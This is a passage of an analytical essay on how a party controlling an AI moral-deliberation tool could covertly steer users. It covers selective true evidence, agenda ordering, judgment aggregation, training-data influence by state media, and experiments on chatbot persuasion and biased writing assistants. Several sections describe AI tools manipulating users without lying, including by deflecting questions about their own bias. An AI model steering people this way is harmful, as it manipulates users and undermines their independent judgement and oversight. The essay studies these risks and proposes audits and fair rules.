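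Hardwig's argument covers only questions on which there is evidence and on which long study makes people more reliable, so it doesn't settle the matter for either side. In a footnote, Hardwig refers to separate work that treats moral reasoning as a dialogue between presumed equals.

The possibility of capture weakens the optimists' case for AI in particular. If the duty to avoid wrongdoing is a reason to follow a better judge, it is also a reason to stay away from a judge whom somebody may have bribed. A man who relies on his aunt's moral judgment knows her and can guess at her motives, but he knows much less about whoever wrote an AI's system prompt.

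The controller of a tool can still influence users when the tool gives reasons for its conclusions. A user who follows an argument about assisted dying and finds it convincing is no longer taking the conclusion on trust, which should satisfy pessimists who care about understanding. But the user still trusts the tool to have chosen the arguments fairly and got the facts right. When the user objects, the tool may give a fluent answer that the user cannot assess. People are also likely to regard a conclusion they have reasoned their way to as their own, so they have less cause to ask where it came from.

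### Whether users can check

Buijsman and colleagues point out that most equipment gives signs when it is failing. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient in an MRI scanner has stopped holding their breath, and pilots memorize what to do when a warning light comes on. AI systems usually provide no such signs and can give absurd answers with high confidence, so users have little to help them decide when to trust the system and when to stop and think.

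This argument is about ordinary errors, such as a system misreading an unfamiliar case. Deliberate steering is probably even harder to spot, because the controller has a reason to remove signs of it. People may also never discover that moral advice was mistaken.

In one respect, though, moral arguments are easier to check than scientific ones. Hardwig could not read the papers behind relativity, but almost any adult can follow an argument about assisted dying, notice that it ignores people who feel pressured by relatives, and think of a case it gets wrong. Users can check the arguments they see fairly well, but they find it much harder to know which arguments are missing, or whether a user with different views would have seen the same ones.

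### What reliance does to judgement

Users might become worse at checking a tool's output over time. Buijsman and colleagues gathered evidence of this from several professions. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and became less able to do their tasks without it. Doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. Auditors who had worked mainly with support software did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Students reviewing their peers' work gave specific, useful feedback with an AI tool's help, but wrote shorter, more generic comments after researchers took the tool away.

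These studies vary in strength. The financial professionals were describing themselves. The student study was short and, as Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge, may show that the students never acquired a skill, not that they lost one. More importantly, the studies all concern professional and academic tasks. Moral judgement might hold up better, since people practise it daily with their families and colleagues whether or not they use AI. But because nobody grades it, it might also decline without anyone noticing.

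Much probably depends on how the tool works. In the experiment by Enríquez and colleagues, a model that only asked people to spell out their arguments made them better at taking other perspectives. An app that only delivered verdicts would not give its users practice in spelling out arguments.

Some loss of skill is harmless. Few people regret being worse at mental arithmetic now that they have calculators, and Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may reasonably give up some ability to code unaided. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. Capture adds another reason for concern, because people need their own moral judgement to notice that a tool has gone wrong. People who lose confidence in that judgement will be slower to overrule the tool, and may then consult it more.

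### The cost of leaving

Political theorists call what a person loses by ending a relationship the exit cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who depends little on their employer because they could easily find an equally good job.

Leaving an ordinary chatbot looks easy, since opening a different one takes a minute. Leaving a tool like Forethought's proposed reflection coach would be harder, because a user who could not take its psychological map elsewhere would have to start again. Emotional attachment can also make leaving harder. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said they could no longer go for a walk without it.

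A citizen who distrusts the official software used in a public consultation can stop using it, but may then lose a say in the decision, and switching to another chatbot does not restore it.

So this premise is weak for many individual users and fairly strong for participants in official processes. But being able to leave easily protects people only if they have a reason to leave. Users will abandon a chatbot that is rude or slow, but most will stay with one that is charming and useful, even if it is slightly biased on an issue such as inheritance tax.

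### One change for everyone

Leaders who wanted to influence moral opinion have usually needed many people's help. A church that wants to change what it teaches about divorce needs the cooperation of thousands of priests, and some will refuse or talk to the press. The controller of a deliberation tool may need only a few employees and a new paragraph in the system prompt to make a similar change.

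Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, explains that power can be small over each individual and still large over the whole group. Suppose 30 million people, evenly divided, are about to vote on assisted dying. If a tool switches the vote of one person in 200, always in the same direction, 150,000 people change sides and the favoured side wins by 300,000 votes. If 150,000 voters had instead changed their minds after talking to friends, many of the changes would have cancelled out.

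Lazar also considers how much of a person's life the power covers and how many people it reaches. Both are large for a general-purpose assistant, which may advise many people on work, children and politics.

A change may not reach everyone equally, since one tool can give different users different answers, as America.gov's chatbot did about the 2020 election. Millions of people could notice a change that does reach everyone. A careful controller might therefore steer only some users, or steer each user differently, giving up some reach for secrecy. Either way, a single party makes the decision, and this premise is the best supported of the four.

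### Asking the tool about itself

Suppose someone who now uses the ministry's tool to think through most things reads an article accusing the tool of favouring assisted dying. The obvious next step is to paste the article into the tool and ask whether the accusation is fair. If the ministry has captured the tool, it could also have prepared it for this question. Without denying anything, the tool could summarize the article accurately while dwelling on its small sample, then suggest that reasonable people disagree about what counts as bias.

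Hardwig noticed a milder version of this problem with human experts. A patient who doubts a doctor can ask other doctors, but that means relying on more experts. Still, the other doctors are different people, and at least one of them may be honest, whereas someone who asks a captured tool about itself is still relying on the same tool.

A tool could also influence what its users count as a fair answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes what Michael Thompson calls "constitutive domination", in which a community's norms shape how people reason until they accept the power over them as legitimate. If a tool's answers for years give great weight to official expertise and little to personal conviction, its users will tend to believe officials over critics when the two disagree about the tool. Even users who judge carefully will be judging the tool by standards it helped to give them.

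Most people have sources of moral ideas other than the tool, without which this loop would be very hard to escape. They had parents and teachers before they had chatbots, and they still have friends who disagree with them. A nurse who has watched many people die has reasons for a view on assisted dying that a system prompt can't remove. The anthropologist James Scott studied slaves, serfs and others under far harsher control, and found that they kept dissenting out of their masters' sight while appearing to consent in public. Institutions such as the press also help. Reporters noticed America.gov's inconsistent answers within a day of its launch, though those answers concerned a question of fact, not a moral one.

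Users can also ask who runs the tool and what that party would gain if they came to agree with it, which requires no skill in ethics. Hardwig thinks laypeople may fairly have this kind of suspicion about experts. These questions may lead users to discuss assisted dying with somebody else first, though they won't settle whether it is wrong.

These checks are real, but they could weaken. Friends and newspapers are less useful as checks if they have all relied on the same tool, especially where one controller is behind several of them. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent American news articles. People usually seek a second opinion when something seems wrong, and well-hidden steering gives them no reason to seek one. Someone who argues about politics over dinner every week will hear objections without looking for them, but the Replika users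 who replaced some of their social life with a chatbot have fewer such conversations.

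## How a controller can steer without lying

A controller can steer deliberation without lying by having the tool show only selected true considerations, take questions in an order that suits the controller, or report a group's views in whichever accurate way is most useful to the controller. Economists and political theorists have studied each method mathematically, mostly for courts, committees and parliaments, and have shown that all three can change the outcome even when everyone involved reasons without mistakes.

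### Which considerations to show

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and what to ask the witnesses, but must report all the results truthfully. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. By choosing a less informative investigation, the prosecutor can raise that to 60%.

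The same arithmetic applies to a deliberation tool. Suppose a company that sells meat substitutes offers a tool for thinking about food and animals. A user brings it 100 moral claims, gives each a 30% chance of being right, and will act on any claim that reaches 50%. The tool tests each claim against objections and truthfully reports support if the claim survives. The company has chosen the objections so that every right claim survives, along with three in seven of the wrong ones.

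If the user's 30% is accurate, 30 of the claims are right, and the tool reports support for all of them. It also reports support for 30 of the 70 wrong claims, since 3/7 of 70 is 30. Half of the 60 supported claims are therefore right, and a user who hears that a claim survived should raise its chance to exactly 50%:

P(right | support) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

So the user acts on 60 claims out of 100 while knowing that only 30 of them are right.

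The company cannot do better than this with a user who reasons correctly and knows how the test works. Evidence will raise some of that user's estimates and lower others, but the average must still be 30%. If the user acts on a share *s* of the claims, each with an estimate of at least 50%, then 0.5 × *s* cannot exceed 0.3, so *s* cannot exceed 0.6.

The tool doesn't make the user more accurate either. Without it, the user would act on none of the 100 claims and be wrong about 30. With it, the user correctly acts on those 30 and correctly rejects 40, but wrongly acts on the other 30, and these mistakes suit the company.

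Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start from the same 30%, that the user knows how the company chose the objections, and that the company cannot hide or alter a result. They also assume that the user goes along with the company at exactly 50%, though the company could avoid relying on this assumption by letting slightly fewer wrong claims through.

Finally, the user's behaviour has to change in a jump. If the user cut down on meat in proportion to their estimate, the average cut would be the same with or without the tool, and the company would gain nothing from selective testing. The method therefore suits a controller who wants a yes-or-no decision, such as a vote or a donation, better than one who wants slightly more favourable opinions.

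Surprisingly, this works even on someone who knows about it, so telling users how the tool selects objections would not be enough to protect them unless they could also get a fuller test. Most users of a real tool would not know how it selects objections, which makes the controller's task easier. A user who believed that only one wrong claim in seven survives would expect 10 wrong claims to pass along with the 30 right ones, and would raise their confidence in a supported claim to 75%. The company could then let many more wrong claims through before the user noticed.

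A human adviser may also find it hard to follow such a rule, because it is always tempting to look again after a disappointing result. Software can apply the same rule in millions of conversations.

An obvious objection is that the company may not know which moral claims are right. A prosecutor can order a DNA test, but no laboratory test can show whether eating eggs is wrong. A company that knows no more about ethics than its users cannot design objections that apply only to wrong claims.

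I think this defeats the example as told.

But Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the hidden fact can be whatever the most informative investigation available would show. For a moral question, that could be the conclusion the user would reach after considering every argument the tool could offer. A company can learn this without being any wiser about ethics, by paying a few hundred people to read all the arguments and record their conclusions. If the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the full set of arguments would be convincing, every number stays the same. The user acts on 60 claims, but would have acted on only 30 after seeing all the arguments.

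This version proves less, because it shows only that the tool leads users away from where their own full reflection would take them, which may not be the truth. It also requires the arguments to have a definite balance for each user, whatever their order. And users may think of a missing objection or hear one from a friend. But a controller who knows more about the arguments than careful users do can still steer them by choosing which true statements to show.

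This kind of selection would leave a pattern. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution, the judge is certain whenever she acquits and only just persuaded whenever she convicts. An auditor could show a random sample of the tool's users every consideration the tool had available. In the example, those users would reverse half of their decisions to act but none of their decisions to reject a claim. Ordinary carelessness would probably produce mistakes in both directions.

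Investigators who can see the prompt may also find the cause of a slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) traced a pro-life slant in X's "Explain this post" feature to one component of X's prompt.

A fair rule would take the choice of considerations away from the controller. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers one candidate. It studies a method in which a model asks simulated members of the public which considerations matter most before answering a contested question, such as whether to have compulsory military service. The model cannot ask everyone, so it needs a fair way to choose.

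Suppose the tool simulates 1,000 people and has room for ten answers. Each person gets one token, and each place requires 100. The rule first counts only answers that people value very highly, then gradually lowers the bar. Once the people who value an answer enough to meet the current bar have 100 unused tokens in total, that answer gets a place, which uses up 100 of their tokens. Two hundred people who agree therefore have enough tokens for two places, and a majority of 600 cannot take all ten.

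Kraiczy and colleagues tested a version of this on political questions and on personal dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum. Their version met their standard of proportionality more often than random selection or a common clustering method. But someone still has to choose the population and build accurate simulations of it. Kraiczy and colleagues also leave open how the model should turn the ten answers into one reply, and a controller could slant the reply at that stage.

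Proportionality has a further drawback in moral deliberation, because the best argument may be one that hardly anyone has thought of. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a proportional rule would have given slavery's defenders most of the space. The rule works well for reporting what people think, but a tool that helps people decide what to think should probably also reserve some space for strong objections, however few people hold them.

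### What to discuss first

Suppose three residents use a tool to decide which plan their council should fund: home care (A), breaks for family carers (B) or more care homes (C). Their rankings, from best to worst, are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each plan loses to one of the others, so the result depends on which two the tool compares first.

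| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The plan that enters the voting last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the winner, even though everyone votes honestly and the tool's output contains nothing false.

Adding options gives the controller even more power. Let D be the same care homes as in C, built by a more expensive contractor who happens to own the tool. Each resident ranks D just below C, so the rankings are A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A and C-D-A-B. If the council already plans to build C, the tool can first propose B, which beats C by two votes to one. It then proposes A, which beats B, and finally D, which beats A. Three majority votes take the group from C to D, although all three residents prefer C.

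A famous theorem shows that this example is not an isolated case. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters choosing among options that differ in at least two ways, such as how much to spend on care and how much of the cost patients should pay. Each voter has an ideal combination and prefers options closer to it. Usually, for every option there is another that a majority prefers. In that case, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, however extreme. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences.

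The theorem describes what is possible in principle, but Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* why agenda control is much harder in practice. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences, and voters must vote sincerely and be willing to switch to an option they like only slightly better. If voters can see the whole agenda in advance and know what the others want, they can vote strategically and limit the outcomes the agenda setter can reach.

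The status quo's place in the voting order matters too. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally vote on it last, so a proposal has to beat it to pass. This rule would have protected the three residents, because they would have voted unanimously for C over D.

The number of votes also limits how far a controller can steer a group. Feld and colleagues consider every line that divides the voters' ideal points so that no more than half lie on either side. The smallest circle that touches all these lines, called the "yolk", marks the rough centre of opinion. If the yolk is small, moving a group away from the centre takes either many votes or proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other. Most realistic agendas will therefore end near the centre.

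AI could weaken some of these limits. A tool that has interviewed everyone has a good deal of information about their preferences. If its users never talk to one another, they will struggle to coordinate their votes. And a tool that predicts votes instead of holding them could go through thousands of proposals without boring the participants.

A person with a settled ranking will choose the same plan whatever order the plans come up in, but people who consult a deliberation tool often have no settled ranking. Someone might compare the plans two at a time on cost, dignity and fairness, and each time choose the plan that is better on two of the three. The criteria can then conflict in the same way as the three residents' preferences, so that the last plan to come up wins.

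To detect misuse, auditors could collect participants' full rankings and check whether a different order would have changed the winner. One such case proves little, because the controller's favourite would win about a third of these circular contests if the order of three plans were random. But it would win ten out of ten only about once in 59,000 times.

The simplest fair rule is to collect complete rankings and count them together, as the Habermas Machine does, so that there is no order of votes to manipulate. If the preferences are perfectly circular, a lottery can break the tie. A tool that has to take things in some order can randomize it. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, an AI mediator receives the positions of simulated lawmakers in random order before drafting a statement.

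None of this helps if the controller chooses the questions. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated questions from examples written by the designers, who then removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One example was whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which may suggest that they have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández objects that choosing the questions this way conflicts with the political scientist Robert Dahl's requirement that members of a democratic association control its agenda, but accepts that the same tool could work with questions chosen by the participants, which would be fairer.

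### How to write the group statement

Even if a group has discussed the right questions in a fair order, someone still has to say what it concluded. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show why this can be difficult. Suppose three people agree that assisted dying should be legal only if adults have a right to choose when to die and doctors can reliably tell when a patient is under pressure. They judge as follows:

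| | Adults have the right | Doctors can tell | Assisted dying should be legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A ministry that favours legalization can have its tool report that most participants believe in the right and most trust doctors to detect pressure, while a ministry that opposes it can report that most participants are against changing the law. Both reports are true, but they would lead a reader to opposite conclusions.

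The conflict is even sharper in another of List and Pettit's examples. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so each premise passes by two votes to one. Voting on the premises would therefore commit the group to a sacrifice that all three reject.

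List and Pettit consider voting rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat all people alike and treat all propositions alike. They prove that no such rule can always produce a group view that is complete, consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

A group can avoid inconsistent collective judgments by giving something up. It can let one person decide, require a very large majority and leave many questions unanswered, or give some propositions priority, usually by voting on the premises and accepting whatever follows. But nothing marks certain propositions as the natural premises. Someone who is certain that assisted dying is wrong may reason backwards and conclude that there is no right to it.

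A controller can also avoid a vote on the conclusion. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to say that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair drops that question and instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would raise prices. Different majorities say yes to each, and together the answers imply that prices will rise. Dietrich finds that almost all the voting rules proposed for such cases are open to this kind of manipulation, though to different degrees.

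This kind of misuse is fairly easy to detect. An auditor can ask the participants whether they accept what the group statement implies. In the pay example, all three would say no. The auditor could also check records of which questions the tool considered and dropped, and compare its statements across many topics. If the tool reports premises when they favour its controller and conclusions when the premises do not, the selection is probably deliberate.

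A fair procedure would settle which votes count before anyone casts them and report any conflict between premises and conclusion. If the group needs a single statement, it also needs a fair way to choose one. The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions reasonable weight on average, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine's voting rule does not guarantee this in every group. Suppose a model produces 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

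Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of participants all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a particular one, they can block it. In general, a share *t* of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than 1 − *t* of the alternatives. Under this rule, even 2% of the participants could block the insult by agreeing that the 99 neutral statements were better.

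However, how much a minority can veto depends on what the model tends to write. If a controller adjusted the model so that 60% of its statements insulted the minority, a minority of 30% would prefer only 40% of the alternatives to an insulting statement and could no longer block the insults. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the range of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. Tessler and colleagues note that the original Habermas Machine did nothing special to make its candidate statements diverse or representative, beyond removing exact duplicates.

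Another approach, from *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), uses a language model to write a short list of statements, rather than a single one, to represent a whole population. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The list is unfair if at least 20 people would all reach some level of satisfaction with another statement but all fall below that level with the statements assigned to them. Fish and colleagues prove that their procedure never produces an unfair list if the model can perfectly predict how much each person would like a statement and write the best statement for any group.

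Real models make mistakes, so Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, prove a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as the model's answers get worse. They also make the length of each statement proportional to the number of people it represents. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would give a misleading picture of the group, so their rule would give nine-tenths of the words to the larger side.

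These guarantees limit honest errors better than deliberate ones. A controller can make the model's predictions as inaccurate as it likes for a group it wants to silence, and the weaker guarantee then provides very little protection. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions of their preferences so that they can correct them. *Habermolt* goes further by letting each participant's AI representative write and rank candidate statements, so no central mediator writes them. However, a representative may slant its statement to win, and somebody still controls the model behind it.

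Outsiders can also test the finished list without access to the model. Fish and colleagues collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 Americans, condensed them into five statements, and surveyed a fresh sample of 100. They matched each new person with one of the statements, keeping the groups equal in size. Of the new group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. If a controller had left out a fifth of the population, a survey like this would probably reveal it.

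## What experiments show about steering

A controller can change a society's moral views through a deliberation tool only if the tool favours the controller's side, its users change their minds, and those changes last and spread instead of fading or cancelling out. Researchers have tested each step, though mostly on political questions and usually one step at a time.

### Can an outsider move the tool?

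The company that runs a tool can slant it by editing the system prompt. Outsiders cannot do that, but they can publish text that developers later collect for training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies, five of them on China, to investigate whether governments that control their own press already influence chatbots this way, including foreign companies' chatbots.

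The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers then print. The team had about 530,000 of these, plus 199,000 articles from an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". In the first study, they looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who filtered out official websites would still collect most of the state's wording.

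AI companies rarely reveal what they train on, so the second study looked for traces of state media in finished models. The researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases common on the Chinese web in general.

The third study was an experiment in which researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weights model that had seen little Chinese, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than those of the original model. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model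 answered that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers, which were unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose that answer about half the time, as they would by chance. The fifth study used questions people had asked online and found the same pattern in several commercial models.

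The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the local language rather than in English. For countries with the freest press, the language made little difference, or the answers in English were slightly more favourable to the government.

None of these studies is conclusive alone. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and Chinese text may be more favorable to China for reasons unrelated to state control. Training a small model a little further may not resemble what companies do with large ones. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together, which seems reasonable, since scripted news had a stronger effect than other news on the same subjects. The commercial models in the paper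 are now old, but the team repeated three of the studies with the newest models at publication and got the same results.

The researchers believe this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, so it is not capture. But a government that wanted to attempt capture could learn from the paper where it would be most likely to succeed. The researchers expect the most influence from an institution that publishes a lot, words its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is little spoken in other countries and scarce in training data. A national church could meet all three conditions. However, the studies measured how models describe governments, and it is not yet known whether a church could change a model's answers about divorce in the same way.

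### Can the tool move a person?

People seem willing to take moral advice from a chatbot. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked Americans whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read an exchange in which ChatGPT advised for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Among those who read advice in favour, 70% thought pushing the stranger was right, compared with 27% of those who read advice against.

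When the researchers then removed ChatGPT's argument and left only its recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%, not significantly different from the first pair. The same thing happened when they attributed the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor". Krügel and colleagues suspect that people who face two bad options welcome any advice that gets them out of the dilemma, and find reasons for it afterwards. If so, requiring a tool to give reasons would protect its users less than one might hope.

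The gap of more than 40 points probably overstates what would happen outside an experiment. Participants judged a bizarre case right after reading the advice, with nothing at stake. The researchers counted only those who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. The advice dated from December 2022, and later versions of ChatGPT stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) recorded people's judgements and then showed them a model's arguments for the other side. In the bridge version of the trolley problem, 37% of participants reversed their judgement, as did 32% in the version where a person diverts the trolley by pulling a switch. Some of them might have changed their minds if they had only been asked to think again.

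The evidence about political views is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

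The AI also beat professional canvassers, by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Practising against the AI did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it match the debaters by writing messages of about 50 words and waiting about 90 seconds before sending each one. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under these limits, compared with around 37 without them. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true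 ones. When more of a partner's claims were wrong, participants were almost no more likely to feel that it had made things up.

This would help a controller who steers users by choosing which true considerations to show them. A user would struggle to recall enough opposing facts to balance three dozen accurate ones in favour of assisted dying, and an auditor who checked those facts one by one would find nothing wrong.

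People also argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI rather than a person, according to experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026). Participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Many people assume that a chatbot's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

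### Covert steering over eight weeks

Researchers arranged all these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to capture. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and the third group then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

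Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through its attempts to persuade them.

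In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible in the real world by now, and finds no evidence of them.

These are good reasons to doubt that an ordinary chatbot will quietly change how a country votes, but they apply less well to deliberation tools. The covert chatbot could steer users only when they mentioned economic policy, which many people rarely do. Someone who opens a deliberation tool to think about assisted dying has already raised the subject and wants to discuss it at length. A captured tool would therefore get as much of the user's attention as the AI in the open conversation, and its purpose would stay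 secret, as the covert chatbot's did.

How strong its effect would be depends on why the covert chatbot did so badly. Secrecy itself is probably not the cause, because research on disclosure suggests that people resist at least as much when they know what an AI is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 British policy positions on which AI had already proved persuasive. Participants who saw a notice before the chat revealing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions changed their views less on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A simple label made little difference.

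Disclosure doesn't always weaken persuasion, however. *Just the Facts* (2026) used AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories and found no detectable loss of effect when the researchers told them in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief in the theories still fell by about 9 points. The AI became clearly less effective only when it couldn't use facts. People may mind being persuaded less when the question has a factual answer. Either way, neither study gives a reason to think that hiding the aim makes persuasion weaker.

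That leaves two likely explanations for the 1-point result: the subject seldom came up, or the chatbot had to argue gently to avoid detection. The subject's rarity wouldn't protect users of a deliberation tool, but the need to avoid detection might, because users would soon suspect a tool of campaigning if it made 37 claims for one side and none for the other.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a captured deliberation tool. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that made neutral conversation. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating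 was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Opinions about how severely to punish the act changed much less consistently. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants did not notice the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

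The main weakness is the rule for choosing which way to steer people. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle, so the ratings could have shifted without its influence. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The neutral conversations are a poor check because their initial ratings averaged 5.4, so high ratings falling and low ones rising would have cancelled out. A larger experiment that chose the direction at random would be much more convincing.

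### How long the effects last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by several of the researchers who tested AI against debaters, also included a follow-up with participants after the experiment. Simon puts its average effect at around 10 points. The table compares the effects that remained at follow-up in the studies that measured moral and political views.

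| Study | Views measured | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Moral | 43-point gap between opposite advice with reasons | No follow-up |
| Teng and colleagues, toward strictness | Moral | Up 1.25 on a nine-point scale | Up 1.48 after about two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, toward leniency | Moral | Down 0.39 on a nine-point scale | Down 0.53 after about two weeks |
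| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Political | About 10 points | 36–42% of the effect left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

Teng and colleagues say their effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation. The political studies followed far more people, and their effects faded. The effect of human persuaders faded even more, from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage in raising donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants another chance to donate.

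A single conversation therefore seems a poor way to change someone's values permanently. But people return to a deliberation tool, and a controller could repeat the same slant each time. The experiments do not establish whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate or whether people would become used to them. Eight weeks of covert argument had little cumulative effect, perhaps again because the subject rarely came up.

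### Slanted writing help

AI may also influence the many people who ask it to help them write. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after the researchers had warned them about the bias. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Tsirtsis and colleagues, cites similar work in which co-writing with an opinionated model changed the opinions people expressed without their noticing. People don't always hold the opinions they express, since a tired writer may simply accept a suggested sentence, but others will still read that sentence as the writer's view.

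Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how much ordinary editing changes a text. They gave nine models from five families human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. They told the models to improve the posts and turn the arguments into posts, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

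All the models introduced slants, mostly in the same directions across model families. In one of the two datasets, Google's Gemma 3 moved posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The researchers counted only edited posts that stayed on the writer's original side, so users might easily accept these changes. A hesitant post in favour of AI in schools, for instance, might become enthusiastic.

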